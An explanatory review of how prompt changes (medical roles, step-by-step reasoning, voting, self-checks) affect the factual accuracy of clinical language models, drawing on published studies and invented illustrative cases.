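# Making clinical language models more factually reliable by changing only the prompt

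## What a prompt can and cannot change in a medical answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Clinicians use these models to draft discharge summaries and suggest diagnoses, and patients ask them about symptoms and medicines. The replies read fluently even when they are false, and some give a wrong dose or cite a guideline that does not exist.

One way to try to make a model's medical answers more accurate is to change the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. The prompt includes the user's question, any patient details that come with it, and usually a system prompt, the standing instructions that a hospital or software company places before every conversation. Changing the prompt takes minutes, needs no training data, and is easy to undo. How much it improves accuracy depends heavily on why a given answer was false.

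### From prompt to answer

A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model can predict well which fragment comes next in an enormous body of text. After training, the weights stay fixed.

To answer a question, the program cuts the prompt into fragments (short words or pieces of words), combines them with the weights, and computes a probability for every fragment that could follow. It picks one, usually from among the most probable, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. After the words "The antidote for paracetamol poisoning is", the fragments that spell "acetylcysteine" get a high probability because many training texts continue that way. The program never looks the fact up. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this procedure allows flexible, fluent writing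 but does not by itself guarantee that the writing is factually consistent.

Changing only the prompt changes a model's input but not its weights. *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 tutorial by Liu, Liu and colleagues, turns the vague question "What are the treatment options for diabetes?" into one about a 50-year-old man with type 2 diabetes, heart disease and reduced kidney function who cannot tolerate metformin, and asks for alternatives under the 2023 guidelines. The patient details give the model new information to use in its answer. Mentioning the guidelines only tells the model to follow them, because their text is not in the prompt. If the model learned the 2023 recommendations imperfectly, its answer may cite them and still get them wrong, which is one reason Liu and colleagues tell clinicians to check every output against the literature or a trusted database.

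Two other methods do more than reword the prompt. Retrieval searches a collection of documents, such as current guidelines, and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, so the model receives facts that its weights may lack. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further, usually on a smaller, more specialised set of examples.

### Four kinds of factual failure

A false medical answer can come about in at least four ways, and a prompt writer's chances differ greatly between them.

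- The model lacks the fact. A regulator lowers the maximum dose of a drug in March, and a model whose training ended in January gives the old maximum.
- The model has the fact but does not use it. Asked directly, it states that metformin is contraindicated when kidney filtration (eGFR) is below 30, yet it recommends metformin for a patient whose record lists an eGFR of 24.
- The model accepts a false premise. A user writes, "Since amoxicillin isn't a penicillin, what dose suits my penicillin-allergic patient?", and the model supplies a dose.
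- The model commits to an answer when information is missing. Told only that a 50-year-old man has chest pain, it diagnoses acid reflux.

In the metformin case, the model's weights and the patient's record already contain everything needed for a correct answer. An instruction to list the patient's contraindications before recommending a drug would put the relevant fact into the text from which the model computes its recommendation. An instruction to check the question's assumptions first might correct the amoxicillin error, and explicit permission to say that an electrocardiogram and blood tests are needed might correct the chest pain error. None of these instructions is certain to work, but each could help the model use information it already has.

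The lowered dose is different, because no wording can bring out a fact that is in neither the weights nor the prompt. A model can occasionally infer a fact from related ones. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that letting models built for step-by-step reasoning think before answering made at most about a fifth of the facts they had apparently not stored answerable. A regulator's new limit offers little to infer from. (A prompt writer can of course paste the new limit into the prompt, but that is retrieval done by hand.)

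Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, provide the most direct test of how many errors a change of prompt can correct. They asked two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, general-knowledge questions. When the first answer was wrong, they asked again with about ten paraphrases, several instructions and several output randomness settings, without adding information. At least one variant produced the right answer for 62% of the wrongly answered questions. For another 36%, no variant did, and the model never expressed doubt.

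The 62% figure is generous because one success among many attempts was enough to count, and some successes may have been lucky guesses. On the typical recoverable question, only one in six to one in eight paraphrases gave the right answer, depending on the model. A clinician who asks once can't know which wording will work. Calderon and colleagues' main finding is that strong models store many facts they fail to produce on request. They also compared two styles of phrasing and found no significant difference in overall performance. These results suggest that rewording mostly changes which questions the model answers correctly, whereas a useful prompt has to improve answers across many different cases.

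Kim and colleagues also added one instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The share of errors that no variant corrected and that the model always stated with confidence fell from 36% to 4%, while the share on which it expressed doubt under at least one variant rose from 2% to 32%. So when a model lacks a fact, a prompt can sometimes get it to say so instead of stating something false, even though the prompt cannot supply the fact. These were small models answering trivia, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in a clinical model.

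Sorting errors this way helps in choosing a remedy. *HACK (2025)* separates hallucinations that occur even though the model has the relevant knowledge from those that occur because it lacks that knowledge. It reports both kinds in several models and datasets, and notes that finding the limits of a model's knowledge helps to decide when retrieval or fine-tuning is necessary.

### Measuring a change

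Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Differences in accuracy are given in percentage points. A rise from 60% to 66% is a gain of six percentage points but a relative gain of 10%, and advertisers may quote the relative gain because it is the larger number.

The definition of hallucination rate is less settled. A hallucination is broadly a statement that is false or that its source does not support, but some researchers count whole answers, others count single sentences, and many include answers in which the model expressed doubt. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles and found that only 35% restricted the term to confident or plausible errors. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what the researchers counted.

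Abstention rate is the share of questions on which the model declines to give a definite answer. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Withholding uncertain answers can make a model more accurate on the questions it does answer, but it can also reduce the total number of correct answers. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, asked Google's Flan-PaLM model each question 41 times and withheld the answer when the repeated answers disagreed too much. The questions came from MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice items in the style of the US medical licensing exam. With 45% of answers withheld, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%, compared with 67.6% in their main run, where the model answered everything.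 Because the model answered only 55% of the questions, it gave about 45 correct answers per hundred questions, over twenty fewer than in the main run.

A paired comparison, which runs two prompts on the same cases with the same model, is the fairest way to see such trade-offs. For example, a hospital could add the line "If the information is insufficient, say what is missing" to its system prompt, then test the prompt with and without that line on ten invented cases with known answers.

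| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| New prompt | right | right | right | right | withheld | wrong | right | right | withheld | wrong |

The new line changed half the outcomes, but accuracy alone does not show this because it is 60% under both prompts. Wrong answers fell from 40% to 20%, and abstentions rose from zero to 20%. The new line corrected the answers in cases 7 and 8 and replaced a wrong answer with an abstention in case 9. It also replaced a correct answer with an abstention in case 5 and with a wrong one in case 6, which is the case a clinician should read first. Testing each prompt on a different set of ten cases would not have shown these case-by-case changes. Ten cases are far too few to rule out chance, but the same layout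 works for a thousand.

### How exam scores raised expectations

Much of the early optimism about prompting came from results on MedQA. In December 2022, Singhal and colleagues raised the best score from about 50% to 67.6% using Flan-PaLM. They did not train the model further, though its earlier training had included some medical tasks. It scored 60.3% when the prompt included a few solved questions, and the same when those examples also included written reasoning steps. The rise from 60.3% to 67.6% came from sampling eleven answers and taking the most common one, not from changing the prompt's wording.

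The same paper introduced Med-PaLM, whose prompt included a string of numbers that the researchers learned from 40 examples by clinicians. Nobody could have typed that part, though people sometimes cite the model as a success of prompting. Clinicians judged 62% of Flan-PaLM's long answers to be in line with scientific consensus, against about 93% for Med-PaLM. However, the share containing inappropriate or incorrect content rose slightly, from 16.1% to 18.7%, a difference of about four answers in 140 that could easily be chance. The successor, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5% on MedQA in May 2023, but Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, reached that score by combining a stronger base model, fine-tuning on medical questions and repeated sampling.

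The stronger case for prompting alone came from Microsoft in November 2023. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) raised the MedQA score of OpenAI's GPT-4 from 81.4% to 90.2% without changing its weights, which put it above the fine-tuned Med-PaLM 2. Their method, Medprompt, finds the five most similar questions in a bank of solved ones and adds them to the prompt, along with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote. It then asks the new question five times, shuffling the answer options each time, and takes the majority answer. The reasoning added 3.4 percentage points, and the worked examples and the shuffled voting added about 2.2 each, although these shares depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts.

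Medprompt was more than a set of instructions. It needed a bank of solved exam questions and five runs per answer, and it shuffled the multiple-choice options, which a patient's question does not have. Its scores therefore do not show that a good enough prompt can turn a general model into a reliable medical one, though it is easy to see why people drew that conclusion. The Medprompt researchers warned against reading the scores as evidence of value in practice, and added that better prompting "may also make any remaining hallucinations even harder to detect".

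Within a year the advantage had largely disappeared. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 96.0% on MedQA with a simple prompt. Reasoning models are trained to reason at length before answering, without being asked to. Adding five worked examples to the prompt lowered o1-preview's score, though voting across repeated runs still helped.

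The leading models now score almost the same on MedQA. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) gave fourteen models the same prompt, and the best two scored 94.7%. A model with nine billion weights, small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines, scored 91.9%, more than GPT-4 had scored with the full Medprompt method. Scores have risen less on PubMedQA, which asks whether a research abstract supports a conclusion. The best score there was 81.6%, compared with GPT-4's 81.2% in 2023.

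When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from three of the exams, mean accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that fall is probably an artefact, since a "which of the following" question can have several defensible answers without its options. Even so, the fall is a reason to doubt that exam scores carry over to a clinic, where nobody supplies the options. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) found in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* that automated attackers, with up to five rounds to alter each question, could overturn a median of 94% of the MedQA answers that models had first got right.

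Developers have begun to report results on harder, more open-ended tests alongside the exams. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), for instance, includes results on a difficult subset of HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations graded against written criteria. Longer responses tend to meet more of these criteria, so an instruction that merely makes a model write more can look like an improvement.

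## Giving the model a medical role

A role prompt tells the model who it is, for example "You are an emergency physician." Developers usually put it at the start of the system prompt, and researchers often call the role a persona. The practice is nearly as old as ChatGPT. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) cites a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 that recommended the formula "Act as a" followed by a role.

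Giving the model a medical role could plausibly make its answers more accurate. Emergency physicians generally write more accurately about chest pain than the general public does, so a prompt that makes the model's text more like a physician's might also improve its facts. But the sentence assigning the role contains no medical facts, so at best it helps the model use knowledge it already has. It could also change only the tone, making wrong answers sound more like a doctor's.

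### Expert roles on factual questions

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles, from occupations such as lawyer to family roles such as mother, on nine open models. Under each role, the models answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam that includes medicine. No role significantly improved accuracy over asking the question alone, and some lowered it. Choosing the best role for each question in hindsight would have raised accuracy considerably, but the researchers' methods for predicting that role often did no better than picking one at random.

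Later results are more mixed. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Giving the model an expert role helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. They also gave the models irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, which sometimes lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points.

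Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert roles reduced factual accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with the shortest version of the role and 66.3% with the longest. Yet on a separate test of written answers, expert roles raised the scores for writing, extracting information and science questions. A language model graded those answers, and Hu and colleagues think the science role raised scores by producing a format that the grading model scored higher, since the role added no knowledge.

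Giving larger models a medical role barely changes their accuracy on medical exams. *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (Liang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in seven doctor roles on three sets of exam questions. Accuracy mostly stayed within two percentage points of the same models' scores with no role or with an irrelevant sentence instead. More senior roles didn't improve accuracy either. GPT-4o answered 80.2% of the MedQA questions correctly as a medical student and 78.2% as an expert doctor.

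In three of the models, Liang and colleagues also identified the internal units whose activity changed most when they added a given role, then switched those units off. The models' answers got worse by nearly the same amount whichever role's units they switched off. If a model had a separate way of reasoning as a resident, switching off the "resident" units should have hurt its answers as a resident more than its answers as a medical student.

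Small models can lose much more accuracy, which matters to a clinic that wants to run one on its own computers. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, tested five models with two to seven billion weights on 200 questions from each of three medical datasets. Under a physician role, Phi-3 Mini's accuracy on MedQA fell from 44.5% to 26.5%. In the results table, Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.2 both gained about five points on PubMedQA compared with the original wording, although the abstract concludes that the role lowered accuracy in all models and datasets. Part of Phi-3 Mini's fall on MedQA may also come from the scoring method. Hariprasad cut each answer off after ten text fragments and counted it as wrong if no valid option had appeared, so a reply that opened in character could fail before it reached its answer.

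Some evidence suggests that assigning a role can help. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, a systematic review, reports that a brief expert role raised accuracy across seven models from 83.6% to 90.0% on questions about using antibiotics to prevent heart infection after dental work. But the underlying study, *Accuracy of large language models for infective endocarditis prophylaxis in dental procedures* by Rewthamrongsris, Burapacheep and colleagues, used only 28 true/false questions, so the gain was fewer than two questions per model.

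Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found a larger exception in epilepsy. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, they gave eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, more than 1,200 descriptions of seizures and asked in which of seven brain regions each seizure had started. Casting the model as a clinical expert improved accuracy, with a performance difference of 13.7%. A role may help more here because it indicates how to read the description. For example, an epilepsy specialist would recognize lip-smacking as a sign of a temporal lobe seizure, while most people would think it irrelevant. The role also raised the models' confidence, which is a drawback because the clinicians who checked the reasoning found that correct answers could rest on invented knowledge and inaccurate citations.

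### Emergency roles in triage

Roles have much larger effects on triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, than on exam questions. Triage leaves more room for judgement than most exam questions, which have one right answer whoever is asked.

*The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared six system prompts that differed only in the role they gave the model. Four described the model as an emergency department physician, an emergency department nurse, a bold physician or a cautious one. The fifth called it a helpful assistant, and the sixth gave no role. Each role was a single sentence beginning "You are a". The paper tested five medical models: four sizes of HuatuoGPT-o1, which writes out its reasoning, and MedGemma-27B, which does not.

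The triage cases came from 1,466 emergency department patients with a suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain) and from a separate set of 201 routine-care cases. The model had to choose whether each patient should stay at home, seek routine care or seek emergency care.

For the emergency patients, the physician and nurse roles improved calibration and raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points compared with the helpful assistant role and with no role. In the routine cases, the same roles often made the models less accurate and worse calibrated. The abstract describes these losses as "comparable margins", but the results section reports a fall in accuracy of about 10 points, half the size of the gain. It also reports a fall of about 20 points in some smaller models, but in how often the written answer matched the option to which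 the model had assigned the highest probability.

The 20-point gain for emergency patients is probably the top of the range. Abdullahi and colleagues call the overall improvement modest, but emergency patients made up 88% of the triage cases. If a gain of 20 points for them and a loss of 10 for the other patients had been typical, overall accuracy would have risen by about 16 points.

### A lower threshold for "emergency"

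The role may simply have led the models to answer "emergency" more often, without improving their diagnoses. This could explain the results, because that answer is usually right in an emergency department and usually wrong in a family doctor's surgery.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, divide a triage decision into an estimate of how likely an emergency is and a threshold, the likelihood above which the patient should go to hospital. The right threshold equals the harm of an unnecessary referral divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of a missed emergency. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. Two doctors who agree that a patient has a 20% chance of a stroke can still disagree about sending her to hospital if they weigh these harms differently.

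A lower threshold for answering "emergency" could produce gains in one setting and losses in another, as in this example with invented numbers. Without a role, a model answers "emergency" for 70% of true emergencies and 10% of other patients. With a physician role, its risk estimates stay the same but its threshold drops, and the two shares rise to 90% and 20%. Each setting has 100 patients.

| Setting and prompt | True emergencies | Emergencies caught | Unnecessary referrals | Correct decisions |
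|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department, no role | 90 | 63 | 1 | 72 |
| Emergency department, physician role | 90 | 81 | 2 | 89 |
| Primary care, no role | 10 | 7 | 9 | 88 |
| Primary care, physician role | 10 | 9 | 18 | 81 |

The same change in behaviour raises accuracy by 17 points in one setting and lowers it by 7 in the other. If *p* is the share of patients with a true emergency, accuracy changes by 20*p* − 10(1 − *p*) points, so in this example the role raises accuracy when more than a third of patients have an emergency.

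A less accurate prompt can still be better for patients. In the primary care example, the model catches two more emergencies with the role but makes nine more unnecessary referrals. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but if a missed emergency is more than four and a half times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the less accurate prompt is the better choice.

The figures in *The Persona Paradox* fit this explanation fairly well. Abdullahi and colleagues measured what they call risk propensity, the share of all cases a model labels high urgency, whether or not the label is right. Medical roles raised it by as much as 0.21, or 21 extra cases per hundred. They also raised the ratio of over-triage (too much urgency) to under-triage (too little).

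The explanation also depends on most of the emergency department patients having had true emergencies. The paper doesn't state that share, but its other numbers give a rough lower limit. As a bold physician, MedGemma labelled 87% of cases as emergencies and made about 73 over-triage errors for every 100 under-triage errors. Because it missed more emergencies than it raised false alarms, it labelled fewer emergencies than there were. So, assuming that both figures cover the same cases, more than 87% of the patients needed emergency care, including the great majority of those from the emergency department. In such a group, almost any push towards "emergency" raises accuracy, even one that ignores the individual patient. This could also explain the better calibration, because shifting probability to "emergency" nearly always shifts it to the right answer.

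The role could still have made the models somewhat better at telling sick patients from well ones. The 21-point rise and the 20-point gain are both maxima, perhaps from different models, so their similar size may be partly coincidence. Asking each model for a probability of emergency, with and without the role, would show whether the role improves its ranking of the patients or only moves the threshold for calling a case an emergency.

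### What clinicians preferred

Abdullahi and colleagues also gave the models 466 patient questions designed to draw out unsafe replies, such as harmful advice or an overconfident diagnosis. Three clinicians, who also co-wrote the paper, compared pairs of answers without knowing which role had produced them. When they were at least 50% confident, they preferred the medical role's answer for safety 77.5% of the time.

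That is a clear preference on thin evidence. The average agreement between clinicians was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43 (0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect agreement), and it rests on 16 responses. The researchers had also picked only pairs on which three LLM judges had agreed unanimously, so the differences were probably clearer than usual. (In half of those pairs the judges had preferred the non-medical answer, so judges and clinicians seem to have disagreed fairly often.)

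When the clinicians compared the reasoning behind triage decisions instead, their preference for medical roles fell to 59.2%. They reported low confidence in 95.9% of those responses, too many for the researchers to calculate agreement. Preferring one answer to another doesn't establish that either is correct, and doctors may well like answers written in a doctor's voice. The LLM judges sometimes ranked the nurse role below the plain helpful assistant on factual accuracy, for example when the largest Llama-based model answered questions that invited misdiagnosis or health misinformation.

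### Temperament and priorities

Adding an adjective to the role is not a reliable way to adjust the threshold for calling a case an emergency. HuatuoGPT-72B labelled 72% of cases as emergencies in the role of a cautious physician and 69% in the role of a bold one. MedGemma showed the opposite pattern, with 85% for cautious and 87% for bold. In three of the five models, both adjectives modestly raised the share compared with the plain physician role.

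The word "cautious" may be part of the problem, because the prompt did not define it. A cautious doctor could be one who sends every doubtful case to hospital or one who avoids drastic steps.

Telling the model what to prioritize seems to work better. *Decomposing Persona Prompts for Simulated Clinical Reasoning* (Harada, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 Pro on 28 invented emergency cases, using four versions of a clinician role. The clinician was either busy or had time, and was told to put either safety or efficiency first. When told to put safety first, the model proposed about 1.3 more tests per case and gave patients it sent home more specific instructions on when to come back.

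Four of the cases contained a trap, such as chest pain in which a drug that prevents clots would be dangerous until the doctor had ruled out a tear in the aorta. The model fell into the trap in all eight runs of those cases when given the role of a busy, efficient clinician, but avoided it in all 24 runs with the other three versions of the prompt. It listed the correct diagnosis among its top five in all 224 runs, even when its plan was unsafe. The study tested only one model and four traps, and Harada alone scored the answers that needed judgement, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

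Yamin and colleagues went further by telling models, in ordinary language, how many times more or less serious it was to miss an emergency than to refer a patient unnecessarily. They tried seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, on 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The more capable models followed the instruction closely over most of the range. Claude models shifted their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, while GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely shifted theirs when run without reasoning. The study did not test roles, so it shows that a prompt can move the threshold but not whether "You are an emergency physician" does so.

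They also found that the threshold varies considerably between models when the prompt doesn't specify priorities, so leaving out the role isn't a neutral choice either.

### Choosing and testing a role

A prompt writer who wants a role should pick one that fits the patients the model will see. A model told to act as an emergency physician on a family practice's advice line will probably send too many people to hospital. Abdullahi and colleagues tried only emergency roles, so it is not known whether "You are a family doctor" would avoid this. Fit can also depend on the topic in unexpected ways. *Prompt design in large language model health coaching chatbots*, a scoping review, describes a comparison in which professional framing generally brought answers closer to clinical guidelines than patient-style framing did, although patient-style framing did better in nutrition.

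The role should be short, with no name, personality or life story. If the real aim is to miss fewer emergencies, the prompt should state that directly, for instance, "Missing an emergency is ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral." The hospital's clinicians should set this ratio, not the prompt writer, because it is a clinical decision. A role is the wrong way to fix a missing or outdated fact.

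Each setting then needs its own paired comparison, with and without the role. If the settings are pooled and 88% of the test cases come from the emergency department, a large gain there will mask almost any loss in primary care. For triage, the results should list missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals separately, because a role can reduce one while increasing the other.

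## Asking for reasoning steps and self-checks

Asking for reasoning steps, unlike assigning a role, makes the model write text that it then uses to compute its answer. A relevant fact written early can therefore help, and an early mistake can do harm. Researchers have found both effects in medicine, and the largest studies reached opposite conclusions.

### Four techniques

A chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to write out reasoning steps before its final answer. The best-known version just adds "Let's think step by step." A prompt writer can also name the steps:

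> List the patient's kidney function, other conditions and current medicines. For each drug you consider, state whether anything on the list rules it out. Then write one recommendation on a last line that begins "Recommendation:".

A few-shot prompt includes a few solved examples, often to show the model what a good answer looks like. (Researchers call a prompt without examples "zero-shot".)

> Record each allergy as drug and reaction. For example, the note "came out in a rash on penicillin in 2019" becomes "penicillin; rash". Do the same for the note below.

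Majority voting, also called self-consistency, puts the same question to the model several times and takes the most common answer. The replies have to be able to differ, so the software either allows some randomness or shuffles the answer options between runs. The prompt only needs to make the answers easy to compare:

> Which of these six conditions is most likely? Reason briefly, then write only the condition's name on the last line.

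Voting helps if the model is usually right. Suppose that each run has a 60% chance of giving the right answer and that the runs are independent. The chance that at least three of five runs are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

If each run has only a 40% chance of being correct, the same calculation gives 32%, so voting is less accurate than a single run. Real runs are also not independent, because they come from the same weights and tend to repeat the same errors. This usually makes the gain from voting smaller than the calculation predicts.

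A self-check gives the model its own draft and asks it to look for errors:

> Below are a patient's record and a draft answer. For every drug in the draft, check the dose, allergies, interactions and kidney function against the record, and quote the line you used. Then correct the draft and list your changes.

A self-check uses the same weights that produced the draft. It might catch an allergy overlooked in the draft, but it is unlikely to correct a dose limit that the model learned incorrectly.

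### Where steps made answers worse

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. The texts came from patient records, case reports and online consultations, and the tasks included classifying diagnoses, extracting details from notes, answering questions and summarizing. They compared a prompt asking for the answer alone with one asking for step-by-step work and a detailed analysis before the result.

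Scores fell for 82 of the 95 models with the step-by-step prompt. GPT-4o's average score fell from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 44.8 to 43.3. No model gained more than 2.2 points. When the researchers tried four other pairs of wordings on four of the models, scores fell every time, by 1.2 to 3.3 points.

The paper's conclusion that weaker models lose the most is true only of relative losses, which averaged 9.9% in the weakest fifth of models and 5.8% in the strongest. The strongest fifth lost more points, an average of about 2.4 compared with 1.7 in the weakest, according to the paper's list of models. The weakest models started with scores of about 22 or less, so a small drop was a large percentage. Choosing a stronger model therefore doesn't remove the problem.

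Wu and colleagues also found that the loss grew with the length of the reasoning. For GPT-4o, it rose from roughly 5% on the items with the shortest reasoning to 15% on those with the longest. Harder items often lead to longer reasoning, but scores without reasoning steps fell much less on the same items, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern.

The loss was smaller when the reasoning stayed close to the note. The researchers used software to list the medical concepts in each note and in the model's reasoning, then calculated two measures. Coverage is the share of the note's concepts that the reasoning mentions. Overlap is the number of concepts found in both texts divided by the number found in at least one. If a note contains four concepts and the reasoning mentions three of them plus two that aren't in the note, coverage is 3/4 and overlap is 3/6. Higher coverage and higher overlap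 were both correlated with better scores and a smaller loss from reasoning. These correlations don't prove that forcing a model to write less, or to quote more, would remove the loss.

An LLM judge then checked the written reasoning on three difficult tasks for hallucinations, defined as claims that the record didn't support or that were medically false. It found them in 7.7% of GPT-4o's responses and in 23% to 28% of those from three open models. A clinician who reviewed a sample agreed with nearly all of the hallucinations the judge had flagged, and noticed that models sometimes treated a patient's past condition as current.

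Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, found a larger drop in accuracy in a small model. They tested the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, on 4,183 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The model answered 47.6% of the questions correctly when told to give only the letter of its answer, but 41.9% when told to write out its reasoning steps first.

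The step-by-step prompt corrected 512 wrong answers but made 750 right answers wrong, so the 5.7-point difference is the net result of changes to 30% of the answers. In one of the newly wrong answers, the model identified organophosphate poisoning and named atropine as the antidote, but its recorded choice was neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse.

Adding three solved examples to the plain prompt lowered accuracy by 11.9 points to 35.7%, a larger drop than asking for steps caused. With the examples, the model answered "A" 76% of the time, although A was correct for only 32% of the questions.

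### How much of the loss is real

Both studies scored answers in ways that could exaggerate the harm. Sadanandan and Behzadan limited each reply to 256 tokens (text fragments), or roughly 190 words. A program then marked a reply wrong if it found no answer letter. This happened to 2.1% of the step-by-step replies and 1.4% of the direct ones, and the researchers rightly point out that this difference is too small to explain a loss of 5.7 points.

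However, the program may also have misread replies in which it did find a letter, because it took the first valid one. In one example from the paper, the model discusses the options in order, starting with "A) Tuberculosis", which it calls rare in children. The reply hits the token limit before reaching a conclusion, and the answer was recorded as A. If this happened often, the program was recording the first option the model discussed instead of the one it would have chosen. The share of answers recorded as A rose from 45.9% to 52.3% under the step-by-step prompt, about as much as accuracy fell. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Rerunning the test with a higher token limit and a labelled answer line would show whether the explanation is correct.

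Another result in the same paper also looks like a scoring fault. Moving every answer option along by one place reportedly cut accuracy to 20.2%, which is worse than guessing. Yet accuracy averaged 45.1% across four different option orders in the paper's voting experiment. Scoring the reordered questions against the old answer key would produce very low scores like the 20.2%. Reply length is a less likely explanation for the damage from the solved examples, because those replies needed only a letter.

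The 95-model study has a different weakness. For question answering and summarizing, Wu and colleagues scored answers by how many words and word sequences they shared with a reference answer. If the reference reads "stop ibuprofen because of kidney injury", the answer "discontinue the NSAID given worsening renal function" is correct but scores close to zero. A step-by-step prompt that changes the wording or length of the final answer could lower these scores without making the answers less accurate.

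Only some of the tasks were scored by word overlap, though. Classification tasks were scored on accuracy, and extraction tasks were scored on whether the model found the right items with all their details. Some models may also have lost points by breaking the required format, since one of the paper's analyses excluded models that gave valid responses less than 90% of the time under the step-by-step prompt. Such failures would matter to a hospital that feeds answers into other software, but they aren't medical errors. The small average loss is probably real for this mix of tasks, but it is less clear how much of it consists of false medical statements.

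### Where steps helped

An evaluation of 11 models on seven tasks designed to provoke medical hallucinations found almost the opposite result. The tasks included exam questions with no correct option, nonsensical questions and requests to identify research papers. The evaluation defined a hallucination as output that is false, illogical or unsupported by clinical evidence in a way that could alter a clinical decision. Asking for reasoning steps significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons tested. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models, rose from 87.6% to over 97%.

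Those tasks test whether a model detects a flaw in the question, and requiring it to discuss each option before choosing gives it more opportunity to do so. Written steps reduced hallucinations, but physicians who audited the remaining ones attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to missing knowledge.

Asking for reasoning steps also helped most models with difficult diagnoses. For *MedReaMM*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 625 published cases, many of them rare or unusual, with patient histories and medical images. They asked six models without built-in reasoning for a ranked list of possible diagnoses, then repeated the test with an instruction to reason step by step first. With the instruction, five models included the main diagnosis in their top five more often. Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose from 38.5% to 49.0%. The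 other four gained between 1.4 and 2.1 points, or about 9 to 13 cases each, so chance could explain some of their gains. The rate for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from 20.2% to 11.8%.

A prompt can also tell the model what to check. In *Prompting is All You Need*, Dymm and Goldenholz (2026) compared simply asking whether to offer a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug with a prompt that set out five steps: extracting the relevant information, working out the timing, checking contraindications, explaining the decision, and discussing risks and benefits. Unsafe recommendations fell from 16.7% to zero for GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, but stayed at 33.3% for two Llama models.

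The study used only three invented patients. With two models, that gives six answers, so a single unsafe answer would produce the 16.7% figure. The longer prompt also included a reminder to look for contraindications, which the bare question lacked, so the comparison tested more than reasoning. The comparison is better evidence for putting a clinical checklist in the prompt than for telling a model to reason.

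### The same method can help and harm

Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, found that prompting produced both gains and losses in the same models. They adapted Medprompt, the method that had raised GPT-4's exam score, into a prompt that combined written reasoning, three worked examples and a vote over three shuffled versions of the answer options. They tested it on 36 teaching cases that followed a patient from first symptoms to treatment.

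GPT-4o's score for choosing diagnostic tests rose from 30.8% to 50.7%, but its score for listing possible diagnoses fell from 71.1% to 56.0%. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (with its built-in reasoning switched off) also improved at choosing tests but got worse at some other tasks. Few of the differences were statistically significant. Only 21 cases included a question about tests, and the researchers set aside about a third of those as a source of worked examples.

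These figures are hard to interpret because the score was the share of correct options that the model selected, with no deduction for wrong ones. If three tests are appropriate and a model orders ten, including those three, it scores 100%. Some of the gain could therefore come from ordering more tests, so the precision figures that the researchers report separately (the share of selected options that are correct) are at least as important.

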